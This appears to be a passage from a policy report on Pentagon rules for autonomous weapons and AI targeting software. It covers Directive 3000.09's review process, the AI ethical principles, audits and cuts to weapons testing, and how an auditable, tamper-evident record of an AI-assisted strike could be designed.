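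A modified weapon falls outside its existing approval if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ substantially from those the officials approved. The service must then obtain new reviews before both development and fielding. Making an existing weapon autonomous for the first time also requires review, unless an exemption applies. Human Rights Watch conceded that these provisions might address an old complaint that armed drones escaped proper review because they began as unarmed surveillance aircraft. The directive does not define "substantially", so when engineers retrain a weapon's software every few weeks, the service has to judge whether the changes since the last approval add up to a substantial difference, even if each is small. It can do so only if the development record shows what the officials approved and what has changed.

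In cases of "urgent military need", any of the four officials in the table can ask the deputy secretary to waive the review. The directive sets no limit on how long a waiver lasts, but *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) notes that a recent law requires the department to tell Congress the expected duration. The 2012 version did not allow the legal review to be waived. The revision dropped that exception, so on its face the deputy secretary can now waive the legal items along with the rest of the checklist. This probably has little practical effect, because a separate paragraph that the waiver does not cover still requires the services to carry out legal reviews. However, the deputy secretary can remove the requirement that senior officials verify the legal review before the weapon goes forward.

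### Three systems on the flow chart

The directive includes a flow chart with four questions to help services work out whether a weapon needs senior review. The first is whether an earlier approval covers the weapon or forces will use it only as a semi-autonomous one. The second is whether it is an operator-supervised system that targets equipment to defend crewed platforms or occupied installations against attacks that leave little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. The third is whether it defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels in a similar way. The fourth is whether it uses only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, as some forms of electronic attack do. If the answer to any question is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary approval process. Otherwise, it goes to senior review.

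Horowitz describes how a crew normally controls the Navy's Phalanx gun directly but can switch it to automatic when more threats are coming in than a person can handle. The Navy has had the gun since 1980 and has recently used it against Houthi missiles in the Red Sea. In automatic mode it is an autonomous weapon, but it needs no senior review because it defends a crewed ship under an operator's supervision. It still has to meet the rules on human judgment, testing, interfaces and auditing. Acquisition guidance should also require officials to document why a weapon is exempt, before development and again before fielding, which would give an auditor at least one document to request.

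Horowitz defends the exemption by arguing that existing processes are enough for the kinds of defences that forces have used for decades. The record in the Gulf and Iraq is less reassuring. A Patriot battery guarding a base in automatic mode would probably qualify for the exemption, and Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003. The exemption has also grown since 2012, when it covered the defence of crewed platforms and installations. The current text adds uncrewed vehicles and vessels, and weapons that protect a base from another location. The old version excluded "selecting humans as targets", and the new one limits these defences to "materiel targets". Neither phrase clearly rules out firing at an aircraft with people in it.

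Horowitz gives the example of a future version of the Air Force's collaborative combat aircraft, uncrewed jets that the service is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. The current plan keeps a human pilot in charge of the use of force, but in his example a later version may attack any enemy bomber it identifies in a war zone. That version would count as autonomous because its operator would have chosen only a type of target, not a particular formation. None of the exemptions would apply, because the aircraft would use lethal force and would seek out bombers rather than defend a ship or base. The Air Force would have to satisfy the three officials before development that the design allowed human judgment and kept the aircraft within its limits, and then show before fielding that it worked in realistic tests. Later training the aircraft to attack transport planes as well could require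 another review.

Horowitz thinks the commander who authorises the mission supplies the human judgment in this case and remains responsible for the result. He expects this argument to be easier to make for bombers than for an autonomous tank, which would meet far more varied targets and circumstances.

Some weapons could count as either semi-autonomous or autonomous. A missile that looks for its target after launch is semi-autonomous if procedures maximise the likelihood that its seeker will find only the target an operator selected. With looser procedures or a wider search area, the same missile could be choosing its own target. The Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* objects that the definitions are imprecise because many existing weapons fit several of them, depending on their mode. The department has partly dealt with this problem by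 treating any weapon with an autonomous mode as autonomous when deciding on review. In 2012 it also had an explicit rule that semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms must not start choosing new targets when they lose communications. That rule has been dropped, but a drone designed to choose new targets in that situation would now have an autonomous mode and would need senior review unless it was exempt.

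### Software that recommends targets

A program such as the Maven Smart System is not a weapon system, so the directive's flow chart, senior review, auditing requirement, testing rules and standard of human judgment do not apply to it. Other policies may apply, including the AI ethical principles.

The directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon expressly includes functions such as identifying potential targets, cueing them to an operator and prioritising them. The directive applies to a target-ranking algorithm built into an armed drone, but not to the same algorithm running on a server at headquarters. It also excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided bombs. An aircrew could therefore use a laser-guided bomb to attack a building that the headquarters software had recommended, and the directive would cover neither the software nor the bomb.

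There are reasons for limiting the directive to weapons. Analysts use too much software, from maps to translation tools, for senior officials to review it all, and the commander who approves a strike must follow the law of war whatever produced the recommendation. These are better reasons for exempting such software from senior review than from the directive's more basic requirements. A program that nominates targets needs realistic tests, a clear interface and continuing data on its errors as much as a drone does, because a person who trusts it too readily may approve a strike based on its mistake. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* that a House committee proposed a measure in 2026 on guidelines for software that supports or recommends decisions about force, including target development.

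The directive also excludes mines, unguided munitions, cyberspace capabilities (even autonomous ones) and unarmed platforms. An unarmed surveillance drone that autonomously finds a target and sends the coordinates to a missile crew is therefore not covered, although the missile may be.

### The dispute over "appropriate"

Human Rights Watch argues that the directive leaves its most important term undefined. Neither version explains what an appropriate level of human judgment is or who decides. The organisation prefers "meaningful human control", because control covers both mental judgment and the physical ability to intervene. It noted that the 2023 revision deleted several references to control. A Pentagon official told campaigners that removing the word was "cleaner" because it had raised questions about what it meant and how it differed from judgment.

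In a 2018 paper, which the Congressional Research Service quotes, the government defended the word "appropriate" as flexible, because no single level of judgment suits every context. The right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare, and even functions of the same weapon. If a sailor had to approve every shot the Phalanx fired during a missile attack, the ship might sink, whereas the operator of a drone circling over a town may have plenty of time to look again. Horowitz adds that "meaningful human control" implies more supervision than many precision-guided weapons already in service have, let alone unguided ones.

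This is a good argument against fixing one level for all weapons, but a less persuasive reason for stating no level for any particular weapon. The comparison with older munitions is also inexact. Nobody can call back an unguided bomb, but the person who drops it has chosen where it should land. A weapon that selects its own target makes part of that choice later, with information the person did not have.

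The directive partly specifies who decides what level of human judgment is appropriate. Three senior officials decide for weapons that need their approval, and the services decide for the rest. However, the officials' checklist repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without explaining it. The officials could settle on a sensible level for a given drone, such as a maximum search area, a time limit and a minimum rank for the officer who activates it. If they included that in the approval, an investigator could later compare it with what the commander did. The directive requires time and area limits but does not require the officials to write down the level of judgment they considered appropriate, or their reasons.

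"Meaningful" would also need interpreting, so changing the adjective would not by itself end the argument. Human Rights Watch's call to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people is more definite. Horowitz also regards these weapons as a hard case. He finds it easier to imagine an algorithm that accurately targets ships or aircraft than one that decides whether an individual is a combatant. But he would leave the decision on whether to allow them to testing and review, and the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon. Whether relying on review is safe enough depends heavily on how the reviews work in practice, and very little about them is public.

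### How many reviews have taken place

In March 2019, more than six years after the first version took effect, a Pentagon spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review". Breaking Defense (2023) suggested that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with enough lethality to need a review, or the deputy secretary may have waived the requirement for those that did. Horowitz's account suggests a third possibility. If many people in the department believed that it had banned autonomous weapons, some may never have proposed one.

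Officials said less about the reviews after the revision. In August 2023 a senior department expert said the review process had started under the new version but the details were "not unclassified", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). A month later a spokesperson declined to comment on the review of any particular weapon. The department's 2019 answer of zero seems to be the only number it has ever made public.

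Congress should learn more from the annual reports it is due to receive. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks AI legislation, these must list the lethal autonomous weapons that the department has approved, refused, begun to review or excused from review. The department can put details in a classified annex, so outsiders may still not learn which weapons are on the list. Some secrecy is justified, because an enemy who knew a weapon's targets and operating limits could plan around them. But an enemy would probably gain little from a count of approvals, refusals and waivers, which would at least show whether the reviewers ever refuse a weapon.

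## The "traceable" principle and the offices that check it

Directive 3000.09 took its auditing requirement from the five ethical principles for AI that the Department of Defense had adopted in February 2020. The department based the principles on recommendations from the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers. They apply to all the department's AI, including software that recommends targets, which the directive does not cover.

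Under these principles, AI should be responsible, meaning that people use appropriate judgment and remain answerable for it. It should be equitable, with as little unintended bias as possible, and reliable, with well-defined uses and testing for those uses. It should also be governable, so that people can shut down a system that behaves in unintended ways. The remaining principle, traceability, is the basis for an audit trail. According to the Department of Defense's *A Closer Look*, it requires relevant personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, its development and its operation, "including with transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation".

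This wording sets understanding as the goal and treats documents as one way to reach it. The documents it lists are development records. It does not mention run-time logs or decision records, although it would be hard to understand how forces operate a system without some of each. Like the directive, it leaves "appropriate" and "relevant personnel" undefined, so a programme manager who wants to comply needs more specific instructions.

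### The documents a programme should produce

The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, published some early practical guidelines in 2021. Its worksheets cover planning, development and deployment. Under the guidelines, a programme should name the person responsible for the mission, find out who owns the data and plan how to roll the system back if it fails.

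Deputy Secretary Hicks signed the department-wide Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway in June 2022. FCW's *The Pentagon's plan for 'responsible AI'* (2022) describes a 47-page document with six themes, including governance, acquisition and workforce, each with goals and estimated timelines. The plan gave much of the work to officials rather than to individual programmes. Within a year, the responsible AI leads in each part of the department were to report good practices, failure modes and ways of reducing risk to the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which the department had formed from four older offices. An investigator could use a shared list of failure modes to check whether a fault had already appeared in another programme.

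The Responsible AI Toolkit followed in 2023, and the CDAO calls it the cornerstone of the Pathway. Its assessment has six steps, including one called "Log for Traceability" in the CDAO's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*. The main documents are data cards, which describe a dataset, and model cards, which describe a trained model and its limits. The CDAO's *Appendix 10. Data and Model Card Templates and Guidance* provides templates for both and a table showing which team role fills in each field.

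Teams also keep a list of "statements of concern" as a risk register. Each statement can be only a sentence or two, but the CDAO wants it to include the likely impact, the likelihood, a priority level and options for mitigation. The CDAO's *Responsible AI Toolkit* includes questions on testing and monitoring, such as whether the team has used tools that estimate a model's uncertainty and how the team knows that people understand the results correctly. The team should also set a schedule for collecting new data and retraining the model.

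### From principle to data card

Suppose a programme office is buying the launcher-finding software from the earlier example and wants to meet the requirement for auditable data sources. The principle does not prescribe a form for this, but the CDAO's slide presentation *DAGR SHIELD and the DoD RAI Toolkit* lists data cards and model cards among the documents that make data sources and model limits traceable.

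The office therefore starts a data card. It might record that the training images came from three drone types, that a contractor labelled them, and that nine in ten showed desert. The team uses the card to write a statement of concern, which says that the training images include few launchers near trees and that the model may mistake fuel tankers for launchers. The team rates the impact as severe, the likelihood as moderate and the priority as high. As mitigations, it proposes collecting images of forested areas and warning analysts when the drone is over woodland. It also decides how to measure whether either mitigation works, for example by counting false matches in a test over forest.

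Six months later the contractor retrains the model with the new images. The Toolkit advises the team to update the cards and statements "as necessary", which leaves the timing to the team. If the team creates a new card for each version of the model, an investigator looking into a strike on a fuel tanker can take the version number from the run-time log and find the matching card. The investigator can then see that the programme office knew about the risk and what the office did about it. If the team has kept only one card and overwritten it, the card may describe images that the model had not yet been trained on at the time of the strike.

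The Toolkit's documents mainly describe how a team built a system and which risks the team expected. Even a complete set of cards would not show whether the woodland warning appeared on the analyst's screen or whether the analyst read it.

### Which documents still apply

The department does not appear to have publicly withdrawn the five principles. In a 2024 evaluation of the effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office's work on AI policy and acquisition, the DoD Office of Inspector General described them as applying to the whole department.

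The Pathway's current standing is less clear. There is no obvious sign that anyone has cancelled it, but its one-year reporting deadline passed in 2023. In August 2025 the department reorganised the CDAO, which was to collect the Pathway's reports, and told the under secretary for research and engineering to update the office's charter. The CDAO has been waiting for that update since.

The Toolkit has never been compulsory. The DoD Office of Inspector General quotes the CDAO's description of it as "a voluntary process", and the CDAO explains that the questions in its risk guide are not criteria for deciding whether a project proceeds. A compulsory assessment for every tool could take a lot of time for little benefit, because the department uses AI for routine paperwork as well as targeting. Teams may also describe risks more frankly when a bad answer cannot stop their project. But a late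 programme can skip a voluntary assessment without breaking a rule, and an auditor who finds no data card has not necessarily found a violation.

### Human review and records for AI-written code

The newest rules are binding but mostly concern how the department makes software. *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), a Department of War instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026, encourages developers to use AI to write code and sets conditions for doing so. It applies to software throughout its life, including software for national security systems, but exempts research and early prototypes until they move into acquisition or operational use.

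At a minimum, a person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to security or safety. Directive 3000.09 does not require this kind of human-in-the-loop approval for an autonomous weapon's targets. Other AI-generated code must go through the same or similar review and security testing as code that people write. Developers must treat it as unverified, check it for subtle bugs and safety problems before adding it, and remain fully accountable for the result. The AI tools must let designated authorities audit and monitor how developers use them.

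Harper (2026), in *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*, read the accountability wording as suggesting that staff could be held responsible if things go badly. If so, a good decision record would protect careful reviewers as well as expose careless ones. However, the instruction's section on AI does not require teams to record what the reviewer examined or how long the review took, so a careful approval and a careless one could look the same on file.

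The instruction also requires teams to record the models, versions and significant datasets "used to generate or test software". This record goes into a package of evidence with the software bill of materials, a list of a program's components. Code.mil's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance*, guidance for the department's software teams, describes an earlier draft that introduced an "AI Bill of Materials" covering models and training data. The final wording could be read more narrowly, as requiring a team to record the AI that helped write or test its code but not the images used to train a target-recognition model inside the product. The stated purpose, which includes tracing "AI-driven components", supports a broader reading.

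Another paragraph may be more useful for the launcher-finding software. Under it, each part of the department must assess the risks of every "AI-enabled capability", define measurable benchmarks, confirm before deployment that the capability meets them, and keep monitoring them while it is in use. As worded, this applies to software that recommends targets. But each part of the department chooses the benchmarks, subject to the department's AI policy and technical standards. The Department of War does not mention the five principles or the Toolkit in the instruction's section on AI.

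### What auditors and inspectors have found

Two offices have repeatedly examined how the department manages AI: the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the department's own inspector general, who also reports to Congress. Their published findings so far have mostly concerned missing rules and plans rather than the records of particular programmes.

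To sample AI programmes, an auditor needs a list of them. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that the department's first inventory left out classified activities and that the department had no full plan for completing it. Officials promised to deal with the omissions in later phases. GAO closed its recommendation for a plan after the department produced a roadmap in response to a White House request for information on AI spending, but that does not establish that the inventory is complete.

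In the same review, GAO recommended guidance on which organisations are responsible for what in AI. The department agreed with the recommendation, but it is still open. The CDAO issued a charter in November 2024, and in August 2026 officials were still coordinating an update to it and a further directive on roles. They expect to finish by April 2027, five years after the recommendation.

The DoD Office of Inspector General ran into the same problem. It had planned to assess how well the CDAO bought and developed AI and made policy. When inspectors found that basic policies were overdue, they limited the evaluation to strategy and policy and left acquisition for a possible later one. A charter due in June 2022 was still a draft two years later. Officials blamed the coordination needed across the department and a shortage of staff to handle policy publications. Both reasons are believable,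 but the inspectors concluded that the delays had left the rest of the department unclear about the CDAO's responsibilities.

Guidance on buying AI has also been slow to arrive. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) drew on the experience of 13 private companies, some of which stressed the need to negotiate intellectual property and data rights. These rights affect the audit trail because a programme office with no right to see a contractor's training data cannot show it to an investigator. GAO found no department-wide guidance and no timetable for writing any. It made one recommendation to the department and one each to the Army, Navy and Air Force. All four remain open, although GAO counts the department's as partly addressed. The services were supposed to write their own guidance after the department issued its version, so the department's delay has held them up too.

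GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that the department, like the three other agencies examined, did not systematically collect lessons from AI purchases. Such lessons, including contract terms on data rights and testing, could help programmes learn from one another. The department agreed to change its policies.

The evaluation closest to targeting is largely secret. In February 2026 two inspectors general finished a joint review of how the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses imagery and maps, had taken over its part of Project Maven. The agency's Maven software detects and tracks objects and people in images and video. According to an unclassified summary in the NGA Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026), the agency had made significant progress and had fielded the technology in accordance with the department's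 policies, but it had no formal process for prioritising and standardising Maven's current and future AI capabilities.

The summary does not cover how often the software misidentifies objects or what records it keeps. The full report may cover these subjects, but the DoD Office of Inspector General lists it as classified, with no redacted version available. The finding that the agency followed policy is reassuring only to the extent that the policy was demanding, which outsiders cannot judge from the summary.

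In June 2026 the inspector general began following up on open recommendations on AI, including those from the CDAO and Maven evaluations. The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026) announces the work but gives no completion date. Recommendations are the main tool of these watchdogs, which can report publicly that an office has not acted but cannot order it to act.

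### The testing office and its 2025 cuts

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is more directly involved in weapons programmes. Congress created the office in 1983, after scandals over weapons such as the M16 rifle and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The armed services carry out most operational tests, in which troops try a weapon under realistic conditions. The director's staff oversee tests of programmes on an oversight list and report independently to the secretary and Congress.

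On 27 May 2025 Secretary Hegseth ordered a large reduction in the office. He also told contracting officers to end its contractor support within seven days, according to the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). The office could ask for contractors again after 60 days, subject to review by the deputy secretary. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) shows that the number of authorised civilian posts fell steeply and then partly recovered.

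| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Members of the two armed services committees gave a higher starting figure in an August 2026 letter to Hegseth (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They cited GAO as reporting a fall from 126 posts to 30 and did not mention the later rise to 45. The two counts may include different posts.

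The office's oversight list also shrank, from 265 programmes in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. GAO attributes this to several factors, so the staff cut may not explain all of it. Based on the figures in the table, the office had about three listed programmes per civilian post before the cut, almost six just after it and just under four by January 2026. This ratio is crude because the posts include administrators and exclude military staff. But the remaining officers told GAO that they had more programmes to cover, programmes outside their expertise, or both.

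### Hegseth's reasons and the critics' reply

Hegseth argued that the office did redundant, non-essential work that the law did not require, and that it slowed the delivery of good weapons to troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*. In his order, he also estimated savings of more than $300 million a year. His argument is a serious one because the services already test their own weapons, and a second layer of review can repeat their work. Troops can also die if delay leaves them facing enemy drones without a defence that would have worked well enough. GAO confirmed that the reorganisation streamlined some processes.

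Better use of data might also let a smaller office cover more programmes. Under the September 2026 software instruction, the director must require testers to accept validated automated test results, security scans and performance data from systems in use, if they are realistic enough. This suits software that changes every few weeks better than waiting for one large test. But someone who understands the weapon still has to judge whether an automated test resembles combat, and officers told GAO that the office had lost much of its expertise.

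Former senior defence officials accepted that the cuts could speed up fielding, but warned that the department could lose its independent check. A service that has spent years developing a weapon has reasons to want it to pass, even if its testers are honest. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the reorganisation "reckless and damaging". The members of Congress who wrote to Hegseth complained that, as of May 2026, the department had given them no analysis to justify it.

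GAO's evidence supports the critics' claims about capacity more firmly than their claims about harm. GAO reported a greater risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls, but, as Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) pointed out, it did not report a confirmed case of a faulty weapon getting through. The warning also came from staff who had lost colleagues and had an interest in restoring the office. But when fewer people look for shortfalls, the lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that there are none.

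The loss of access to data has already happened. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, managed the department's raw test data under contract. When work on the contract stopped, the testing office's staff had trouble getting at the data for about two months. The development record still existed, but those responsible for checking it could not readily use it. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the department needs its own repository. GAO also found that the office had lost some of the secure workspace its staff need for classified programmes.

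Some programmes may avoid this scrutiny altogether. The department has a route called the middle tier of acquisition for prototyping and fielding weapons quickly. By February 2026 only 15 of roughly 110 efforts on this route were on the oversight list, according to the Office of Senator Warren. Testing staff told GAO they were concerned that the services could use the route to avoid some testing requirements. AI projects are well suited to this route because the technology changes quickly. In December 2025 GAO found that the testing policies for this route and for major weapons largely lacked practices such as involving testers early.

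Arms Control Today reported that in 2026 the department's budget request would have cut the office's proposed budget by two thirds. The article does not give the baseline, so part of that cut may be the 2025 reduction carried forward. Hegseth's published reasons concern the 2025 order. Since that order, Congress has required the secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's legal duties. The members of Congress argued that GAO's findings showed the department was not meeting this requirement. The dispute is partly about what those duties include, because Hegseth had presented the cuts as removing work that the law did not require. A Senate proposal would add statutory tests for AI and autonomous weapons to the office's work.

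The office's work is also harder for outsiders to see now. According to the letter, by 31 July 2026 the department had removed all the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. The law requires the director to give Congress an unclassified version of any restricted report, and the signatories argued that Congress had always intended the public to see that version. They asked Hegseth to restore the reports and explain why the department had removed them.

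## What the record of one AI-assisted strike would have to contain

Auditors and testers can examine only the records that someone has kept. Directive 3000.09 leaves the contents of a run-time log open and does not require a decision record, so a programme office would have to design most of a strike record for itself. Suppose a drone is searching a wooded valley for a missile launcher. Software at headquarters flags a truck in the video, an analyst looks at it, a legal adviser and a commander consider a strike, and another aircraft fires one missile. The truck turns out to be a fuel tanker. An investigator who takes up the case a month later would want a record along these lines:

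| Field | Entry for the hypothetical strike |
|---|---|
| Sensor inputs and their age | Video frame, 4 seconds old when the software processed it; radar image, 3 hours 10 minutes old |
| Model version and settings | Version 4.2, with a digital fingerprint of the model file; alert threshold 0.60 |
| Output and confidence | "Launcher", 0.71, with coordinates |
| Alternatives | "Fuel tanker", 0.22; two other vehicles further down the list |
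| Operator's screen | Label and score on display for 85 seconds; the tanker alternative behind a menu that nobody opened |
| Checks made | Analyst had the radar image open for 31 seconds and asked for another drone pass; watch officer refused for lack of time |
| Identities | Analyst, watch officer, legal adviser and commander, each signed in with a personal key |
| Legal assessment | The adviser's conclusion, the relevant rule of engagement and the information the adviser had seen |
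| Civilian-harm assessment | Before the strike: no civilians expected nearby, on the basis of the video alone |
| Approval | 14:04:20, for one missile at one vehicle, valid until 14:10 |
| Release | 14:04:50, with the weapon type, aim point, guidance mode and last moment for an abort |
| Outcome | Impact at 14:05:15; later entries identify a tanker and report two civilian deaths |

The drone, the headquarters software and the aircraft would each keep their own logs, so every entry needs the same strike number. Someone also has to be responsible for combining the logs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which deals with AI agents in general, assigns this job to whoever runs the software that coordinates the agents.

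The record would have to include the age of each input, which is easy to leave out. The analyst compared the video with a radar image that was more than three hours old, and the truck may not have been in the valley when the radar took the image. A reviewer who did not know its age would probably count the image as confirmation.

A confidence score of 0.71 means a 71 per cent chance that the truck is a launcher only if testers have found that about 71 per cent of vehicles with that score in similar terrain are launchers. The version number lets the investigator look up those tests in the development record. The settings matter because a threshold of 0.75 would have kept this truck off the analyst's screen.

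A record of the alternatives shows what the software left out or played down. The Singapore document recommends that developers log an agent's inputs, outputs and use of other tools, as well as the plans it rejected and the influence of any information it retrieved. The military also has a reason to do this. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue in their policy memo, *AI Decision Support Systems*, that such systems shape a decision before any person is involved. If the software offered the commander three ways to strike the truck and no option to keep watching it, the commander's approval is weaker evidence of judgment than it seems.

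### What people saw and checked

The tapes from the Vincennes did not record what the captain and his senior advisers had called up on their screens. Modern software can easily record this by logging each window that a user opens, moves or closes, and an investigator can rebuild the display from that log without a video. The log gives only an upper limit on how long the analyst looked at each window, though, since the analyst may have spent most of the 85 seconds on the telephone.

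*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the American advocacy group ARI, calls on Congress to require a human decision window of at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could obtain waivers, and the rule would exclude defences that have to react faster. Enforcing this rule would require a record of when the window opened. If the label appears at once but the image takes four seconds to load, the operator has only one of the five seconds to consider both. The screen log should therefore record when all the necessary information became visible.

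Procedures can also make people's checks easier to record. A 2026 article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, imagines a commander with 90 seconds to authorise a strike that a partner country's software has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The legal officer has 30 of those seconds. The article suggests that the operator read aloud the recommendation, the confidence score, the model's identifier and the source of its data, and that the commander acknowledge each before authorising the strike. The legal officer would ask five questions, including whether the commander can identify the target as lawful without relying on the AI. Another is what the commander would ask with ten more seconds, and an honest answer would be unusually good evidence of doubt.

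A recording of this exchange would be far more informative than a name and the word "approved". The exchange would also use up part of the 90 seconds, and crews may learn to recite it without thinking. For urgent strikes, the article allows a shorter version in which the commander signs a checklist of the same four elements.

The record also has to identify the person behind each entry, which it could not do if a whole shift shared one login. Rosen and Anderson-Samways want one named person in the chain of command to be accountable for each engagement in which AI helped generate the target. Gubrud and Altmann (2013), in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, suggested that the weapon should work only with physical keys that the operator and commander must keep under their own control.

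The civilian-harm entries cover the staff's estimate before the strike of who might be hurt, and any assessment of casualties afterwards. If there are signs of civilian casualties, the Department of Defense's *DoDI 3000.17* (2023) requires an assessment of whether American operations "more likely than not" caused them. If so, the results should, where practicable, separate deaths from injuries and give a range when the number is uncertain. Nobody directly involved in the event may carry out the assessment. Reviewers begin by matching a report of harm to operations at about the same time and place, so they need to be able to search strike records by time and place.

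New information can reopen an assessment long after the strike, so the outcome field must stay open, and staff should add entries rather than overwrite old ones. The investigator needs to see the original estimate of no civilians beside the later report of two deaths.

### Making later changes visible

After a bad strike, someone may be tempted to change 0.71 to 0.91. A hash chain is a common way of exposing such a change. A hash function, H, turns any data into a short string of fixed length. The same data always give the same string, a change to a single bit gives a different one, and with a good function it is practically impossible to find other data that give the same result. In a hash chain, each entry's hash also depends on the hash before it:

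h(i) = H(h(i−1), record i)

Here h(0) is an agreed starting value. Three entries from the strike would form the following chain, in which the hashes are invented and shortened to four characters:

| i | Record i | h(i) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10, software labels vehicle "launcher", 0.71 | H(h(0), record 1) = 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:03:05, analyst opens radar image | H(7c1e, record 2) = a940 |
| 3 | 14:04:20, commander approves strike | H(a940, record 3) = 03bf |

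If a forger raises the score in record 1, the record's hash is no longer 7c1e. The forger can replace that hash too, but then a940 is wrong, because it was calculated from 7c1e. To hide the change, the forger has to recalculate every later hash, which changes the final hash from 03bf to something else. Anyone who holds a copy of 03bf elsewhere can see that the log has changed. If no such copy exists, a forger who controls the entire log can rebuild it to look consistent.

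An outside copy is also needed to protect the end of the log. If someone deletes record 3, which holds the commander's approval, the other two still form a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes an audit log for AI assistants that share a user's screen, acknowledges that its check detects altered or reordered entries but accepts a log with the end cut off, or even an empty one. Sending the latest hash to another organisation protects everything up to that point, but nothing after it. A sensible rule would be to send it at the moment of approval, before the weapon leaves the aircraft.

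A hash cannot correct an entry that was false when it was written. If the software writes "analyst verified target" whenever someone opens the radar image, the hash chain will preserve that claim even if the analyst closed the image at once. Investigators would need separate evidence, such as the screen log or a voice recording, to discover the problem.

The European Union's AI Act, which does not cover purely military systems, has separate articles on automatic record-keeping and human oversight. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026), which tests durable receipts for decisions by AI systems, argues that logging can support oversight but does not by itself meet the Act's oversight requirement.

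### How much data to keep

Text entries and hashes take up almost no space, but video takes up much more. For example, a drone that records at 5 megabits per second for 10 hours would produce 22.5 gigabytes. A thousand such drones would produce 22.5 terabytes, which would fit on one or two large hard drives. Keeping a year of daily flights by all thousand drones would take about 8,200 terabytes, which is substantial but manageable for a large organisation.

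Sending the video is much harder. A radio link that carries 100 kilobits per second would take about 21 days to send one drone's file, so a drone that flew every day would record video faster than it could be sent.

The programme office therefore has to decide what to send first. Over the same link, a 256-bit hash takes less than 3 milliseconds to send and a 20-kilobyte text record takes 1.6 seconds. Two minutes of video around the strike come to 75 megabytes and take 100 minutes. The drone could send the hash and text immediately, send the clip when the link is free, and transfer the full recording after landing.

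The office should keep the full recording, not just the clip, at least until reviewers have settled what the missile hit. If the truck had stopped at a filling station 40 minutes earlier, that part of the video might be the best evidence that it was a tanker. The office also needs to keep a copy of every model version it has used, but one copy can serve for thousands of strikes.

### Jamming, clocks and captured drones

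A jammed drone can store its entries and send them once the link returns, but they are lost if the enemy shoots it down first. Sending a short record before the drone enters the jammed area would at least preserve its orders, search limits and software version. ARI considers lost communications the strongest operational case for autonomy, so the weapons with the least human supervision may also be the least able to send a record.

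Jamming can affect clocks too, because many devices set their time from satellite navigation signals. An inexpensive quartz clock might drift by 20 parts per million, or about 1.7 seconds a day. After three days without a signal, it would be off by about five seconds, enough to make a launch appear to come before its approval. Devices can log when they last synchronised, so an investigator can estimate the error. The aircraft can also copy the approval's hash into its own release entry. It could not have had that hash before the approval existed, so the order of events is clear even if the clocks disagree. The exact interval between approval and release would still be uncertain.

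A missile usually destroys its own log on impact. Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, proposes that such a weapon send its data to the control station just before it attacks, and that the station store and hash the data. The record would still lack the last moments before impact. A drone overhead might film the explosion, but its video would not show which object the missile's seeker had locked on to.

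Logs that survive a crash can fall into enemy hands. Kallenborn (2025) explains in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger* that downed drones can yield flight logs, images and video. An enemy could use these to work out where American drones search and what their software fails to recognise. Public-key encryption partly addresses this by letting the drone write entries that only someone with a separate key at headquarters can read. The drone can also delete old entries after sending them. But Kallenborn notes that encryption and self-destruct mechanisms hinder investigators as well as enemies. Outsiders who find the wreckage would then depend on the copy held by the force that launched the drone.

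### Records that reviewers cannot reach

Even an intact record may be inaccessible to the people who need it. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) describes commands that kept data on individual spreadsheets. In one case, reviewers could not open a damage assessment because it was on a classified network they had no access to. In another, the military had replaced the system that stored the video, and an American official had to fly to another country to watch it. One American officer told RAND that some data was certainly missing but could not say how much. *Mistakes in War* (2024) lists incomplete or inaccurate strike logs, and overreliance on inadequate video, among the failings of civilian-casualty investigations.

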